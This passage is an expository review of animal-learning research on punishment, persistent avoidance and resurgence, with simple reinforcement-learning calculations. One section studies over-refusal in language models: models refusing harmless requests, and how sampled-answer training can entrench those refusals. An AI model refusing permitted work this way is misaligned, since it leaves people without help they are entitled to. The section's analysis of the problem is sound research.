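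Their measure makes the effect look more permanent than it may have been. They added up each rat's presses over all nine sessions and divided the total by its presses in the last rewarded session. A rat that loses its first hour of pressing carries that loss in its total to the end, unless it later presses more than the unpunished rats do. Silva repeated the experiment with three groups of three rats and reported both kinds of count:

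| Group | All nine extinction sessions, as a share of presses in the last rewarded session (median) | Presses in the ninth session alone (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 70% | 4 |
| 0.5 milliamps | 59% | 3 |
| 1.0 milliamp | 12% | 4 |

The stronger shock had a drastic and lasting effect by the first count, but the groups did not differ by the second. The second count is no better as a test of recovery, though, because nine hours without food had brought every rat close to zero. With so few animals, the groups' average totals did not differ significantly either.

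The rats could show whether they still had the habit only if pressing produced food again, so Silva restored the food for three more sessions. Five of the six shocked rats resumed pressing. One of them, from the 1.0-milliamp group, did not press at all in the first hour but pressed 422 times in the second, more than in its last session before the punishment. An observer who stopped after the first hour would have concluded that the habit was gone. The sixth rat pressed only five times in three hours, and its behavior does not show whether it had lost the habit or was too frightened to press.

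Estes's theory explains how suppression can last without any loss of the original learning. A rat can discover that pressing the lever no longer brings a shock only by pressing it. After mild shocks, it soon tries again and its fear fades, but after severe ones it may stay away for so long that its fear has no chance to fade. By the same logic, severe punishment could also preserve the rat's expectation of food, because a rat that stays away never presses the lever without getting food.

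Punishment can also suppress eating. Church describes an experiment where ten dogs received a shock to the foreleg when they began to eat in a restraining stock. They stopped after fewer than two shocks on average, and none ate there again over three further days. In Solomon's laboratory, puppies that had been swatted for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets would starve if they had only horsemeat, yet they ate pellets eagerly. The punishment completely suppressed their eating of horsemeat, but they were clearly still hungry and able to eat.

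### Renewal after punishment

Moving an animal to a different place can test whether a punished response persists, without first rewarding the response again. In 2015, Mark Bouton and Scott Schepers trained rats to press a lever for food in box A, then gave them both food and occasional shocks for pressing in box B. The shocks quickly reduced pressing, but it returned in box A and, in a second experiment, in a neutral third box, as it does after extinction.

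Bouton and Schepers ruled out the possibility that these results came only from fear of box B, where the shocks happened, and not from learning about the lever. They used two responses. The rats learned the first in box A and received punishment for it in box B, and they learned the second with the boxes reversed. They had therefore received both food and shocks in each box.

Only the first response returned in box A, and only the second in box B. Fear of the boxes alone should have suppressed both responses in both boxes. The result also counts against the idea that the rats learned, in each box, that responses bring shocks there, since that too would apply to both responses. The rats had apparently learned to withhold a particular response in a particular place. An earlier study of extinction had found the same pattern.

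*Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala* provides further evidence that punishment can be this selective. Rats pressed two levers for food, available one at a time. Every tenth press on one lever also brought a shock. The rats came to press that lever less than the safe one, so general fear cannot be the whole explanation.

Estes found that shocks unrelated to pressing suppressed it just as well as shocks for pressing, but Church reviews several later experiments in which the relation mattered. In one, Howard Hunt and Joseph Brady shocked some rats for pressing during a signal and others at the end of the signal whatever they did. Both groups nearly stopped pressing. The rats shocked for pressing kept starting to press and then breaking off. The other rats crouched and froze, and their suppression lasted longer once the shocks ended. Shocks can evidently stop a rat from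 pressing in two ways, by frightening it in general and by teaching it to withhold the response, and a short experiment with strong shocks may reveal only the first.

### Punishment and extinction compared directly

None of this shows whether punishment suppresses a response more securely than extinction does. In 2023, Broomer and Bouton published what they believed was the first comparison of the two procedures within single experiments, with similar amounts of training for both.

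Their first experiment used 32 male rats. For six days the rats pressed a lever in box A, in half-hour sessions in which food became available about every 30 seconds. They then spent four days in box B under one of three arrangements:

- Twelve punished rats could still earn food on the same schedule, but a press also brought a half-second shock of 0.5 milliamps about every 90 seconds.
- Twelve yoked rats could earn food too. Each received a shock whenever its punished partner did, regardless of its own behavior.
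- Eight extinguished rats earned no food and received no shocks.

Extinction reduced pressing faster on the first day, but punishment had reduced it further by the end. The yoked rats gradually returned to pressing about as much as they had at the end of training, so the shocks alone couldn't explain why the punished rats had stopped.

Church had warned in 1963 that yoking is a biased comparison. If the punished rat is the more sensitive of a pair, it stops pressing early, which spares its partner further shocks. If the partner is more sensitive, the punished rat keeps pressing and the shocks continue until both have stopped. On average, the yoked rats will look less affected even if it makes no difference what causes the shocks. This bias could have exaggerated the contrast in Broomer and Bouton's experiment, but it is unlikely to explain why the whole yoked group returned to its old rate,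 since the more sensitive partners should have stayed suppressed.

On the last day, every rat had ten minutes in each box with neither food nor shocks. The punished and extinguished rats both pressed more in box A than in box B, and the two groups didn't differ in either box. The yoked rats pressed equally in both. Punishment had suppressed pressing more than extinction had, but it had no detectable advantage once the rats left the box. With groups of twelve and eight, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and Broomer and Bouton acknowledge that the result may depend on their choice of shock.

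The second experiment tested the effect of time. Sixteen new rats went through training and then punishment or extinction, all in one box, and spent the next seven days in their home cages. Broomer and Bouton excluded one punished rat because it had pressed unusually often despite the shocks. They compared the last minute before the break with the first minute after it. Pressing had recovered by a similar amount in both groups.

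Punishment and extinction looked alike until the third experiment. Another sixteen rats had the same training and the same four days of punishment or extinction, and Broomer and Bouton again excluded one punished rat for the same reason. For the next three days, pressing the lever again produced food, as it had at first, with no shocks. The rats that had undergone extinction returned to pressing much faster than they had originally learned it, while the punished rats regained the habit at about the pace of their own first three days of training.

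Under the usual interpretation of savings, this would mean that punishment, but not extinction, had removed the habit. That is hard to reconcile with the first two experiments, in which the same shocks, given for the same number of days, did not prevent the habit from returning readily in another box or after a week.

Broomer and Bouton propose that food is part of the context. After extinction, the first new pellet takes the rat out of the context in which it learned restraint, much as moving it to another box would. A punished rat learned restraint while food was still available, so the restraint carries over when the lever delivers food again. Consistent with this, Rey and colleagues found in 2020 that free pellets revived an extinguished response more than a response suppressed by negative punishment, which rats had learned to withhold to keep their food.

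Estes's theory suggests another explanation. The shocks had also stopped, which made conditions more like the original training, but a rat that seldom presses is slow to find this out. Both explanations could be right, and neither requires the first learning to have disappeared.

In one sense, therefore, punishment does only suppress behavior, because a punished response can return without new rewards for it. But punishment achieved more than extinction in these experiments, since the punished rats were slower to relapse when the reward came back. People who give up drinking because of its harmful consequences are in a similar position, since they can still buy a drink and it would still have its effect. If the contextual account is right, what they have learned should hold up fairly well where alcohol is available, and less well in a place where they used to drink without those consequences.

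### Is punishment reward with the sign reversed?

Under Thorndike's law of 1913, punishment weakens a behavior just as reward strengthens it, and some psychologists have defended a version of this under the name "negative law of effect". In the simplest version, punishment subtracts from the value of the reward. If the food is worth 10 units to a rat and the shocks take away 6, the rat should press the lever as it would for food worth 4.

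However, punishment could subtract from either the stored strength of the habit or what the rat currently expects to gain from a press. If each shock reduces the habit's strength, the rat should press less everywhere, and only new rewards should restore the loss. Renewal of pressing in a third box is strong evidence against this. If the shocks reduce the expected gain, pressing can return as soon as the rat stops expecting them. Reward and punishment would then be symmetrical, even though punishment had erased nothing.

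The main rival view holds that punishment works by making the animal do something else that interferes with the old response, rather than by acting on that response directly. Edwin Guthrie, an early supporter, observed that when teaching a dog to jump through a hoop, it matters whether one applies the punishment to its front or its rear. Church found some of the best support in a study by Harry Fowler, who gave rats a brief, mild shock as they reached food at the end of an alley. Some ran faster on later trials and others slower, depending on whether the shock made them lurch forward or recoil.

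In a popular version of this view, the competing behavior is avoidance. The punished rat becomes afraid as it approaches the lever and learns to turn away because turning away relieves the fear. Estes had accepted a role for this in 1944, but by 1967 he considered it the weak part of his theory. Nobody had directly observed avoidance learning displacing a punished response. Strong shocks suppress responses quickly and reliably, but rats are often very hard to train to avoid similar shocks. He thought suppression more likely comes first and gives the animal a chance to learn avoidance.

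Estes instead proposed that motives compete. In his theory, a cue such as the sight of the lever produces a response only when it combines with input from a drive such as hunger. Fear of shock inhibits the hunger system, so the response loses that support, even if the rat does nothing else in its place. This explains why a signal for shock suppresses pressing that earns food but can increase pressing that prevents shocks, since fear supports the latter. Estes concluded that he had looked for "the wrong kind of symmetry". He had assumed that reward strengthens connections and had expected punishment to weaken them, but he now thought that both change how strongly motives support a response.

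His theory has more trouble explaining Bouton and Schepers's results with two responses. It can explain why a rat fears one lever and not another, since the fear attaches to the cues closest to the punished response. But the fear apparently did not carry over from one box to the other, even though those cues did. To explain that, the theory would have to assume that the fear itself depends on the place.

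Howard Rachlin took a middle position in 1966. According to Silva, he distinguished a sudden emotional suppression, which occurs whatever causes the shock, from a lasting effect that builds up gradually, depends on the response and is the opposite of reinforcement. If he was right, Skinner's ten minutes of slaps may have been too short to produce much of the lasting effect.

In 1966, Azrin and Holz raised a different doubt about the early experiments. Skinner's and Estes's rats were slapped or shocked only after the food stopped, so the punishment could have signaled that no food was available. When the punishment ended, conditions were more like the original training, and the rats may have pressed more for that reason. Church reports that shocks can work as signals. Pigeons that had earned food only in sessions with shocks later pecked far more during extinction with shocks than during extinction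 without them.

Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, tested this explanation with three groups. Two groups first earned food while receiving shocks, and the third earned food without shocks. The food then stopped for three phases, some with shocks and some without. The third group resembled Estes's rats because its shocks began only after the food had ended, and in this group there was some evidence that the shock served as a signal. All the other changes in responding appeared to result from adding or removing something aversive.

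Shahan and colleagues agree that the effects of punishment are often temporary, but they reject the conclusion that punishment must therefore work differently from reward. That conclusion assumes that reward strengthens a response directly and permanently, which they consider a mistake. Responding for food also declines when the food stops, so temporary effects are not unique to punishment.

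## Why does avoidance outlast the danger that taught it?

If severe shocks have stopped a rat from pressing a lever, it would have to press the lever again to find out that the shocks have ended. An animal that must act to prevent a shock has a similar problem, because if it always acts in time, it never receives a shock, whether or not the danger is still there.

### Dogs that kept jumping

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published the best-known example in 1953. They used a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier that a dog can jump. On each trial, the light above the dog went out and a gate over the barrier rose. Ten seconds later, an intense shock came through the floor and continued until the dog jumped to the other side. A dog that jumped within the ten seconds received no shock. Solomon reports that many dogs began their final run of successful jumps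 after only 5 to 15 training trials.

The experimenters then turned off the shock for good. After 200 trials, at ten a day, the dogs were still jumping, and they jumped sooner than before. Other conditioned responses are much less persistent. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, notes that salivation to a signal for food disappears within several trials once the food stops. An animal that flexes its leg at a signal for an unavoidable shock to that leg stops doing so within a few sessions of the last shock.

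Solomon, Kamin and Wynne also tried punishing the jump by electrifying the compartment where the dog landed. The dog could now avoid all shocks by staying where it was, but most dogs kept jumping, often faster than before. According to Solomon, punishing an avoidance response with the same stimulus that trained it generally strengthens the response at first and only sometimes weakens it after several punishments.

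In a 1961 experiment that Solomon describes, Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished them for running. The rats stopped running sooner if the punisher was not the one they had learned to avoid. A likely reason is that a familiar punisher recreates the conditions in which running used to help. Punishment can also provoke the behavior it follows. *Safety out of control* (2016) describes squirrel monkeys that pulled at their leashes when shocked and could not stop, even though pulling brought the next shock sooner.

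Not all avoidance is this persistent. Wyrwicka reports that it extinguishes after a few unshocked trials if the original shock was weak and the warning was long. Persistence also depends on the response the animal has to learn. Solomon describes dogs that needed roughly 200 to 600 trials to learn to lift a paw to avoid a shock, and rats trained on a similar response that never avoided more than 30% of the shocks. Each success seemed to weaken these rats' response, whereas other rats, which avoided shocks by running around a circular maze, ran more reliably after each success. Responses that were harder to learn also extinguished faster.

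### Relief as the reward

Once a dog has learned to jump before the shock comes, it no longer has a shock to escape, and it gets no food for jumping. The only result is that no shock comes, which is also true for nearly all of the dog's life. Early learning theorists therefore had to explain how something that doesn't happen could reinforce behavior.

Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory of 1947 proposed that avoidance is rewarded by a reduction in fear. The first factor is Pavlovian conditioning, through which the animal comes to fear the warning because a shock follows it. The second is instrumental learning, through which the animal learns that a response ends the warning and brings relief. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) explains that Mowrer regarded the absence of the shock as a by-product. On his view, the animal responds to escape the present warning rather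 than to avoid a future shock.

Every successful jump is also an extinction trial, because the warning occurs and no shock follows. Fear of the warning should therefore fade, and so should jumping, since there is less fear to relieve. Solomon and Wynne answered this objection by arguing that a fast jump ends the warning before fear has time to develop, which protects the fear from extinction. They called this the conservation of anxiety. They also thought that intense conditioning might be partly irreversible, because other researchers had found that dogs' hearts still reacted to an old signal for shock months or years after the last shock.

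Fear does fade, however, while avoidance continues. In 1963 Kamin and two colleagues trained rats to avoid a shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. They then presented the warning while the rats were pressing a lever for food, and measured fear by how much the rats slowed down. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times slowed down less than rats that had avoided it 9 times.

Defenders of Mowrer can reply that slower pressing is an imperfect measure of fear. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* describes one such defense, in which fear is a central state or expectancy that need not appear in outward reactions. This makes the theory harder to refute, but also harder to test. Fear is also hard to rule out in experiments with people. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* reports that avoidance returned after fear extinction when participants could make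 the avoidance response again. But twelve extinction trials had not eliminated their fear, and the little that remained may have been enough to bring avoidance back.

Mowrer's theory also implies that patients should not leave exposure therapy, in which they face what they fear, while they are still afraid. The relief of leaving would reward escape. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether they stopped when their fear was high or low.

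Ending the warning does seem to matter. Wyrwicka describes an experiment by Fonberg in which a dog's avoidance response did not stop the warning, which ended only after the dog had gone ten seconds without responding. Avoidance extinguished completely in four sessions, or 46 trials. Wyrwicka argues that conservation of anxiety cannot be the whole explanation if such a small change of procedure ends the behavior so quickly.

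### Expecting a shock that never comes

Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that avoidance depends on a preference and two expectations. A dog trained to avoid shock by jumping prefers no shock to a shock, and it expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. In their theory, fear still develops through Pavlovian conditioning, but avoidance can continue without it.

Turning off the shock makes only one of these expectations false, the expectation that staying leads to shock. The dog never tests that expectation because it always jumps, and each jump confirms that jumping is followed by no shock. In ordinary extinction, by contrast, each time a rat presses the lever, it learns that pressing no longer brings a reward.

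Krypotos and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't explain how fear and expectation are related. It therefore can't explain why fear returns when something prevents a dog from jumping. Peter Lovibond's later version fills this gap by treating expectation as the source of fear. A dog that can jump expects no shock and stays calm, but a dog that can't jump expects a shock and becomes afraid.

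### The actor-critic account

A standard algorithm from reinforcement learning reaches a similar result without explicit expectations about what each action will cause. It has two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic stores a value for each situation, which is an estimate of how well things will go from there. The actor stores a preference for each action. After every step, both learn from the same prediction error:

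error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

Suppose that a shock counts as −1 and that early shocks have given the warning a value of −1. The other compartment has a value of 0, and jumping itself counts as 0. When the dog jumps, the error is 0 + 0 − (−1), or +1. The result is one unit better than predicted, so the algorithm treats it like an unexpected reward, even though nothing good has happened to the dog. The actor's preference for jumping goes up, and so does the critic's value for the warning.

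In the table below, the actor adds the whole error to its preference, and the critic adds half the error to the value of the warning.

| Successful jump | Value of the warning before the jump | Error | Preference for jumping after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2nd | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | −0.25 | +0.25 | 1.75 |
| 10th | −0.002 | +0.002 | 1.998 |

By the tenth jump, the warning is almost neutral and the error is nearly zero. The preference for jumping stays at about 2, because only another error could change it. If the preference for staying is 0, the dog jumps on about 88% of trials under the softmax rule. Relief teaches the response in this algorithm, as Mowrer proposed, but once the animal has learned the response, it can keep responding without fear.

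A response that earns food lacks this protection. If a lever press earns a pellet worth +1, the rat comes to predict +1, and the first press without a pellet produces an error of −1, which lowers the preference for pressing. When the shock in the shuttle box is turned off, a successful jump still leads to the same result as before, so the error is zero. Persistent avoidance is therefore poor evidence of whether prohibitions create strong or weak values, because even a weak preference lasts if no error changes it.

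Experiments with drugs that block dopamine D2 receptors partly support this division of labor. *Safety out of control* reports that these drugs leave fear conditioning intact but disrupt avoidance learning, as if they affected only the actor. But the drugs may also make animals freeze more, which would interfere with any response that requires movement. The simple account also leaves out innate defenses and whether the animal can control the shock, both of which affect avoidance learning.

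### Why avoidance eventually declines

The calculation above treats the warning as a single moment. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) summarizes a 2008 model by Moutoussis and others that divides the time between the warning and the shock into a series of states. In this model, an animal that jumps in state 1 rarely reaches states 2 to 6, so those states keep their negative values long after the shocks stop. State 1 becomes almost neutral, and the animal can be calm when the warning begins even though the following seconds would still frighten it.

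Now and then the animal jumps late. It might reach state 3, receive no shock, and find that state a little less aversive. It then stays until state 3 more often, which gives it a chance to learn about state 4. Jumps come later and later until they stop, because jumping takes a little effort and staying no longer seems dangerous. Rodents showed this pattern after the experimenters turned off the shock. They jumped faster over the first 20 trials and kept avoiding for many more, but after 270 trials they were staying in the compartment past the time when the shock used to come. The dogs of 1953 might also have stopped eventually, although they had received far stronger shocks and were jumping faster by the end of their 200 trials.

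People with anxiety disorders often don't show this slow decline. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance alone can't explain why. Suppose a socially anxious woman thinks there is a 10% chance that coffee shops are harmless for her. If they are not, she expects people to mock her on half her visits. After one visit on which nobody does, the probability that coffee shops are harmless becomes

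0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

A second uneventful visit raises it to 31%. If she stays at home, it remains at 10%. So avoidance can slow the loss of a false belief, but it can't explain why the belief seems to grow stronger when an anxiety disorder develops.

Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some people count uneventful visits as near misses. The woman might take her own anxiety in the coffee shop as a sign that something terrible had almost happened, so a harmless visit would strengthen her fear. Gamblers make a similar mistake when they treat a near win as a reason to keep playing. This is still a hypothesis for anxiety, and Moutoussis and colleagues propose brain-imaging experiments to test it.

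### Blocking the response

If avoidance lasts because the animal never finds out what would happen without it, preventing the response should help extinguish it. Psychologists call this response prevention or flooding. In 1966 Morrie Baum kept animals for a few minutes on the grid where they had been shocked, without shocking them again, and their avoidance then extinguished rapidly. A gentler form is a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patient gradually faces feared situations, such as having to touch a door handle, and agrees not to wash afterwards.

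In the 2008 model, blocking the jump forces the animal through states 2 to 6. These states are still aversive at first, which explains why a calm animal becomes frightened when it can't respond. Since no shock follows, their values then rise toward zero. The simulated treatment only had to reduce the fear enough for the animal to sometimes stay when the jump wasn't blocked. Staying without being shocked could then reduce the remaining fear.

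But blocking does not always work. Solomon and colleagues put a glass barrier between the compartments, and Wyrwicka reports that the dogs stopped jumping while the glass was there but jumped again once it was removed. They may have learned only that no shock comes while the glass is there. People can draw similar conclusions. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of someone who can board a plane only with anti-anxiety pills in their pocket. If the flight goes well, the person may credit the pills and still think that flying without them is dangerous.

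Even if the animal learns that staying is safe, it learns this through extinction, and extinguished fear can return after a delay, in another place or after an unexpected shock. When the fear returns, the animal has a reason to jump again, and each successful jump prevents it from learning that the danger has passed.

### The hot stove effect

Avoidance can outlast danger even without fear, because a learner that chooses options according to past results stops gathering information about any option it rejects. Jerker Denrell and James March described this general problem in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold.

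Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives +3 or −2 with equal chance. The risky option is better, since its average reward is 0.5. A greedy learner always picks the option with the higher average reward so far. If it tries the risky option first and gets −2, it switches to the safe one. Because the safe option keeps giving 0 and the risky option's recorded average stays at −2, the learner never tries the risky option again.

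Half of such learners give up after their first try. Others begin with +3 but later have enough bad luck to pull their average below zero. If each learner continues until that happens, about 75% eventually abandon the better option for good. Overrating an option corrects itself, because the learner keeps choosing it and soon has more results to average. The learner therefore ends up too cautious, even though its arithmetic doesn't favor caution. Occasional random choices would prevent this but cause some unnecessary losses.

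Unlike the greedy learner, which was wrong from the start, the dogs were right about the shock until conditions changed. In both cases the mistake persists because it determines which evidence the learner gets.

### Overcautious language models

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, which researchers call over-refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) tested 29 models on such requests and found that the problem persisted. Over-refusal looks like avoidance, since a model trained not to give dangerous answers also withholds safe ones. Whether the mechanism is the same depends on how the model learned to refuse and what keeps it refusing.

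The hot stove effect can occur when a model learns from its own sampled answers. Suppose penalties for harmful answers have made a model refuse one kind of harmless question 99% of the time. If training samples eight responses to such a question, there is a 92% chance that all eight are refusals. GRPO then has no learning signal because the refusals all get the same score, even if the grader would have given a helpful answer full marks. Unlike the greedy learner, the model will still occasionally sample a helpful answer, but it may take a very long time to recover.

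Sample answers to harmless questions could help an overcautious model, just as honest examples helped He and colleagues' smaller model stop cheating. This resembles response prevention, because the learner experiences an action it would not have chosen. *FalseReject* found that fine-tuning on such answers substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making the models less safe overall. That doesn't show that a lack of samples caused the refusals, since good examples would probably help whatever the cause.

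Much over-refusal probably has other causes. A model that learned to refuse by imitating written examples did not choose those examples, so its refusals cannot have limited the evidence it learned from. If it refuses a question about how to kill a computer process, it has more likely generalized too broadly from the word "kill". A deployed model whose weights no longer change will also keep refusing, but only because it has stopped learning.

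A model may also refuse because its reward makes refusal the better choice. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns +1, an answer to a harmful request earns −10, and a refusal earns 0. If q is the probability that a request is harmful, answering has an expected reward of (1 − q) − 10q, which is negative when q is above 1/11. The model should then refuse any request with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful, and most of the requests it refuses could be harmless. More samples would only confirm this policy. The remedy is to change the rewards or help the model tell the requests apart more accurately.

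OpenAI changed the rewards when it trained GPT-5 in 2025. Earlier training had mostly taught its models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new method, called safe completion, based rewards on the answer instead. It penalized unsafe content according to severity and rewarded safe answers for being helpful, even if they were partial. OpenAI reported that the model became more helpful and also safer, especially on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. This suggests that having to choose between full compliance and refusal had caused some of the earlier caution. But the new rewards also led the model to give kinds of answers it had seldom tried before, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

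A more direct test would keep the rewards the same but make an overcautious model answer a random share of the requests it normally refuses. Researchers would score those answers with the original grader and continue training. If the model then refused fewer harmless requests, its refusals had persisted because it rarely tried answering. If it refused just as many, the rewards themselves or the model's inability to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones would be more likely causes.

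## Why does an old behavior return when its replacement stops being rewarded?

Shocking an animal for pressing a lever, or blocking its avoidance response, doesn't determine what it will do instead. Therapists and animal trainers often choose a replacement, rewarding it while they stop rewarding the unwanted behavior. The old behavior usually declines as the new one increases. If the new behavior later stops being rewarded, the old one often returns, even though nobody has started rewarding it again. Psychologists call this resurgence.

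### The three-phase experiment

Epstein (1985), in *Extinction-Induced Resurgence*, describes a pigeon in a box with three lit keys. At first, pecks on the right key earned food about once a minute. Then only the center key earned food, and by the tenth one-hour session the bird had stopped pecking the right key. Finally, no key earned food. For forty minutes the bird kept pecking the center key and ignored the right one. As its pecking slowed, it turned to the right key and pecked it nearly 900 times in the last twenty minutes. It pecked the left key, which had never earned food, only seven times in the hour.

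The left key served as a control, because extinction makes animals more variable and perhaps frustrated, so a bird that loses its food might peck anything within reach. An earlier experiment with six pigeons also counts against this explanation. After extinguishing their pecking on one of two keys, Epstein rewarded an unrelated action, such as turning or raising a wing, twenty times and then stopped. The new action faded within about three minutes, and all six birds went back to the key where pecking had once been rewarded. The other key received only one peck during the ten minutes of observation.

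Resurgence can also be useful. Epstein describes a pigeon that had learned to push a small box. It then went at least five days without pecking the box while earning food by pecking a metal plate. When the plate was out of reach behind a wall, the bird stretched toward it repeatedly, then pushed the box under the wall and against the plate.

In the standard modern design, the experimenter trains a target behavior, then extinguishes it while rewarding an alternative, and then stops rewarding the alternative too. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) used this design with 49 rats in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*. The rats earned food on one lever for 25 sessions and were pressing it about 47 times a minute by the end. During the next 13 sessions, the treatment phase, that lever earned nothing, but a second lever delivered a pellet about every ten seconds. Neither lever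 earned anything in the last seven sessions. Ten of the rats could earn food from the second lever in every treatment session. By the end of treatment they pressed the old lever very little, but they pressed it significantly more in the first session without food.

### Relapse during treatment

Clinicians often see resurgence when they treat children who hurt themselves or attack others. In functional communication training, a therapist works out what the destructive behavior gets the child, such as attention or a break from a task. The child then learns to ask for it, for example by handing over a card, and the destructive behavior no longer produces it. Parents can't grant every request immediately, so the therapist gradually lengthens the periods in which asking doesn't work, a process called schedule thinning. Each step resembles a mild version of the last phase of the rat experiment.

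Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, reviewed the records of 20 patients aged 2 to 19. Treatment had reduced destructive behavior by an average of 92%. During thinning, as rewards became less frequent, the behavior returned at least once in 19 of 25 courses of treatment (76%), and in 47 of 111 thinning steps (42%).

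These percentages depend on a generous definition of resurgence. Briggs and colleagues counted a step as resurgence if the rate of destructive behavior in any of the next three sessions was higher than in each of the previous five. If a child's rates fluctuated at random and no two were equal, the highest of the eight would fall among the last three 38% of the time. Sessions with no destructive behavior produce ties, which make such false alarms rarer, but some of the 47 cases could still be due to chance.

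The size of the increases is better evidence. In the steps with resurgence, the highest rate rose on average from 13% of the level before treatment to 66%, and it sometimes exceeded the original level. *Prevalence of resurgence during thinning of multiple schedules of reinforcement* (2021) used five years of records from another program and found resurgence in 97 of 239 steps (41%). When it occurred, the rate in the first session after the step was seven times the average of the five sessions before. Both estimates of size exclude steps where behavior stayed low, so they overstate the effect of a typical step.

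An old behavior returns about as often after a change of place (renewal) as it does when its replacement stops being rewarded (resurgence). *On the scope and characteristics of relapse when treating severe destructive behavior* (Mitteer, Greer and colleagues, 2022) examined 25 consecutive treatments and found resurgence in 76% and renewal in 69%. Each occurred in roughly a third of the individual changes, and relapse did not seem to become less likely in later changes. *Renewal and resurgence of severe problem behavior in an intensive outpatient setting* (2022), which had the largest clinical sample up to that time, also found both in most courses of treatment.

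Longer treatment has done little to keep the old behavior from returning. According to Shahan and colleagues, tightly controlled animal experiments can detect a small benefit, but two clinical studies found no useful effect.

### Reward as part of the context

Bouton's account of extinction offers one explanation, that resurgence is a form of renewal. The rat learns to withhold the old response while pellets are arriving from the second lever, so the pellets become part of the context for that learning. When they stop, the context changes and the inhibition weakens, just as it does when a rat moves to another box.

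If this is right, a reminder of the treatment should reduce resurgence even if it brings no food. Experimenters tested this with a cue that had accompanied the alternative reward during treatment. Presenting the cue after the reward ended reduced resurgence, but only if the cue had appeared in sessions that also included extinction of the old response. Animals did not work harder at a new response to produce the cue, so it had not itself become a reward.

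The account also implies that two changes of context together should bring back more of the old behavior than either does alone. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, had 80 students play a computer game in which clicking a key shot down enemy planes. The first key then stopped working and a second one worked instead. For some students the second key later failed too, some had a 48-hour break before the test, and some had both. Either change alone brought back clicking on the first key, and the two together brought back more. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues also review earlier experiments with people, in which losing the alternative reward and returning to the original context together brought back more responding than the sum of their separate effects.

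Context is hard to define here too. If a child's requests work half as often as before, researchers have to use the child's behavior to decide whether the context has changed, but that behavior is what the theory is meant to predict.

### Resurgence as Choice

Timothy Shahan and Andrew Craig's theory, Resurgence as Choice, makes numerical predictions. In the theory, an animal divides its behavior among the available options according to their relative value. An option's value depends on how much reward it has produced in each session, with recent sessions counting more. If t is 1 for the current session, 2 for the one before and so on, each session's weight is 1/t^c divided by the sum of these terms over all sessions. The exponent c is larger for responses that have earned food at a higher rate.

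A later version, Resurgence as Choice in Context, predicts the rate of the target response as

B_T = k × V_T / (V_T + d₁ × V_Alt + d₀ / A)

V_T and V_Alt are the values of the target and the alternative, and k converts values into responses per minute. A is how strongly the two values together invigorate the animal, and equals a constant, a, times their sum. When both values fall, d₀/A grows and the animal does less of everything. d₁ and d₀ represent what the animal has learned from the presence and absence of the alternative reward. Setting both to 1 leaves a theory based on value alone.

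Suppose a rat earns 6 pellets a minute from the target for three sessions and then 6 a minute from the alternative for three sessions, after which neither pays. With c at 2, k at 100 and a at 1, the value-only theory gives these results:

| Session | V_T | V_Alt | Target's share of total value | Target presses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last treatment session | 0.52 | 5.48 | 9% | 8.5 |
| First test session | 0.35 | 1.68 | 17% | 13.9 |
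| Second test session | 0.25 | 0.84 | 23% | 12.5 |
| Third test session | 0.19 | 0.51 | 27% | 8.8 |

The target lever's value falls throughout, but the rat presses it more in the first test session because the alternative has lost value much faster. Pressing then declines because neither lever is worth much.

The same arithmetic shows why rewarding the alternative less does not solve the problem. If the alternative produces only 2 pellets a minute, the rat presses the target about 19 times a minute at the end of treatment and 17 in the first test session. There is no resurgence, but the treatment barely reduced pressing. Shahan and colleagues report this trade-off in experiments, where smaller alternative rewards produced less resurgence but also suppressed the target less during treatment.

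### Where the theories disagree

The theories make different predictions about what happens when the alternative reward comes and goes during treatment. Suppose the rat in the example gets no pellets in the middle treatment session. The alternative is then worth less when the test begins, so the value-only calculation predicts slightly more pressing on the target lever, about 16 presses a minute instead of 14. The context account predicts less pressing, because the rat can learn during the session without pellets that the target lever doesn't produce food then either, so the final loss of food is no longer new.

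Several experiments support the context account on this point, with rats and with people. Shahan and colleagues tested how long the sessions without food need to be. Four of their five groups alternated between half-hour sessions in which the second lever paid and sessions in which neither did:

| Length of the sessions without food | Pressing on the old lever when all food stopped |
|---|---|
| No such sessions | Rose significantly |
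| 5 minutes | Rose significantly, and was not detectably lower than with no such sessions |
| 15 minutes | Rose, but much less |
| 5 minutes at first, increasing to 30 | No significant rise |
| 30 minutes | No significant rise |

The rats in all five groups pressed the old lever about equally often over the whole treatment, so the protection did not come with more unwanted behavior during that time. It is unclear whether gradually lengthening the sessions helped, because the result in that group was about what one would expect from its average session length of 17.5 minutes. With only nine or ten rats per group, the experiment could also have missed a small amount of resurgence.

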